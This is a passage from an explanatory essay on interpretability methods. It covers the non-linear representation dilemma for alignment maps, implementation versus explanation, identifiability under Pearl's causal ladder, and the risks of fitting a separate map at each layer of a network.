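Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow more flexible maps, they may find variables that the map computed rather than the network. Using only rotations therefore assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and a successful alignment can't justify that assumption.

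Researchers had the same dispute about probes, since a complex enough probe can learn a task by itself. They tested probes on random labels, plotted accuracy against complexity, and favored probes with short descriptions, but never agreed on a standard. For alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They admit that the close match between rotations and the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy makes linear storage seem more likely, but say they can't formalize this intuition.

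The more often large models store variables non-linearly, the more researchers lose by using rotations. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model, and a later version of their paper, which cites work from 2026, still reports none.

Sutter and colleagues see more evidence against linearity. They cite a study in which non-linear probes recovered sentence structure better than linear ones, but this shows only that the information is present. They also cite the circles and helices described earlier, which a rotation can still isolate. The non-linear extensions of DAS that did well in the 2025 competition are more suggestive, but it is again unclear how much of their higher scores came from computation done by the map itself. The loss from using rotations therefore seems small so far. But most researchers search only with linear maps,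 so the lack of known counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems.

Rotations can be too flexible as well. They perform better than chance on random networks with wide layers, and the subspace illusion can arise with only a single direction. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether linear maps between brain activity and computational models are too permissive or too restrictive.

### Implementation and explanation

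In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem. They argued that simple definitions of computation are trivial, since under them a physical system can count as running a program if its states merely match the program's in sequence. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also affect one another as the program's parts do. Geiger and colleagues consider the new theorem a stronger form of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it holds even when the right causal relations are required.

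They largely accept the conclusion. They say that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can align with it, since the map gives a researcher complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. Researchers see only a small sample of a model's behavior and want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after more training. If the map has little to do with how the network itself works, the algorithm is unlikely to help them make those predictions.

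This reply fits the experiments, in which the flexible maps failed on new names and the random model's alignments in the Alpaca study failed every transfer test. However, Geiger and colleagues go too far when they suggest that reversible networks couldn't learn the maps from the theorem. That was true of the rival with the first object's identity, but the same kind of map succeeded with the equality algorithm and with the names task. Because those maps also worked on new sentences with familiar names, the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in relevant ways, such as by including new names.

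Geiger and colleagues want tighter limits on maps when the goal is to predict new behavior, but they don't propose a general rule. They expect the right limits to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even without exotic maps, several algorithms can align with one network, and one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. Méloux and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which Sutter and colleagues cite.

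Having more than one explanation is sometimes harmless, as when one general description covers both the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Two explanations conflict when they disagree about the intermediate steps. For example, two logical formulas for GPT-2 Small are equivalent, but only one computes $o_1 \land o_2$ as an intermediate step.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should say which alternatives their evidence rules out. It starts with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three levels, and evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at the next.

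| Level | Example question | What a positive result doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does a model's internal state predict whether it will refuse a request? | That the model uses this information to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing the state change how often the model refuses? | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new kinds of request |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful request. Would changing its state have made it refuse? | That the same change works on other requests |

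Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how well the claims matched their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The measure is rough because it assigns verbs such as "encodes" to levels of the ladder, and researchers may use those words loosely.

The gap between the second and third levels is also smaller for neural networks than for people. A medical trial can show that a drug helps on average, but nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Researchers can, however, run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change. It is harder to know which variable the change affected and what else to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues also emphasize the second problem.

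Their more useful idea is identifiability. Evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out every alternative that differs in ways that matter for the claim. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, when only one is magnetic and only a magnet can reveal which. Likewise, if positive reviews in a dataset are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no analysis of those reviews can separate sentiment from topic.

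How much researchers need to identify depends on their purpose. To steer a model, they may need only a subspace that contains the right concept, but to edit one piece of knowledge, they have to isolate that piece. To claim that a model follows a particular layer-by-layer algorithm, they have to identify a lot, because the claim covers every intermediate variable.

### Fitting a new map at every layer

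With unrestricted maps, a chain of steps is no harder to fit by accident than a single variable, even though each step restricts the next. The theorem allows a separate map at each layer, and it covers swaps of several variables at once as well as recursive interchange interventions. Any network that meets the theorem's assumptions can therefore pass the tests for joint swaps, for links between variables, and for bypassing routes. Rival algorithms would pass the same tests, so comparing the proposed algorithm with its rivals becomes essential.

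Even a linear map can hide a missing link. The network that outputs *T* + *P* − *Q* failed the recursive test earlier because its total, at *T*, didn't depend on the partial sum at *P*. Now suppose that all three values reach a later layer, and a new map there treats the combination *T* + *P* − *Q* as the total. This is a weighted sum, so a rotation can isolate it. On the base 2, 3, 4, swapping in a partial sum of 8 changes the combination from 9 to

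$$9 + 8 - 5 = 12$$

Copying that value into the run on 6, 1, 1 gives 12, as the algorithm predicts. Holding the combination at 9 while swapping the partial sum leaves the output at 9, which is also correct. Both tests failed under the previous map and pass now only because one layer is mapped differently. The network hasn't changed, and *P* and *Q* still cancel on ordinary inputs. Causal scrubbing would still detect the problem, because replacing *Q* in the earlier layer changes the output.

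A large model allows an enormous number of possible maps. Separate full rotations for the 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would have about 5.4 billion entries. Researchers could narrow the choice by fitting the map for each variable separately, fixing all the maps, and only then testing the links on new inputs. They could also try one map for several neighboring layers, since a value that stays in the residual stream may keep the same direction. Neither precaution is enough by itself. In the addition example, *T* and the combination both score perfectly on single swaps, so the later test's result depends on which one the search happens to find.

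Experiments that swap whole vectors avoid this problem because they don't fit a map. In the belief-tracking study, the researchers copied the vector that produced the answer "beer" unchanged from another run, so no map could have computed the answer. But a whole vector carries everything stored at that position, and the swap alone doesn't show which part mattered.
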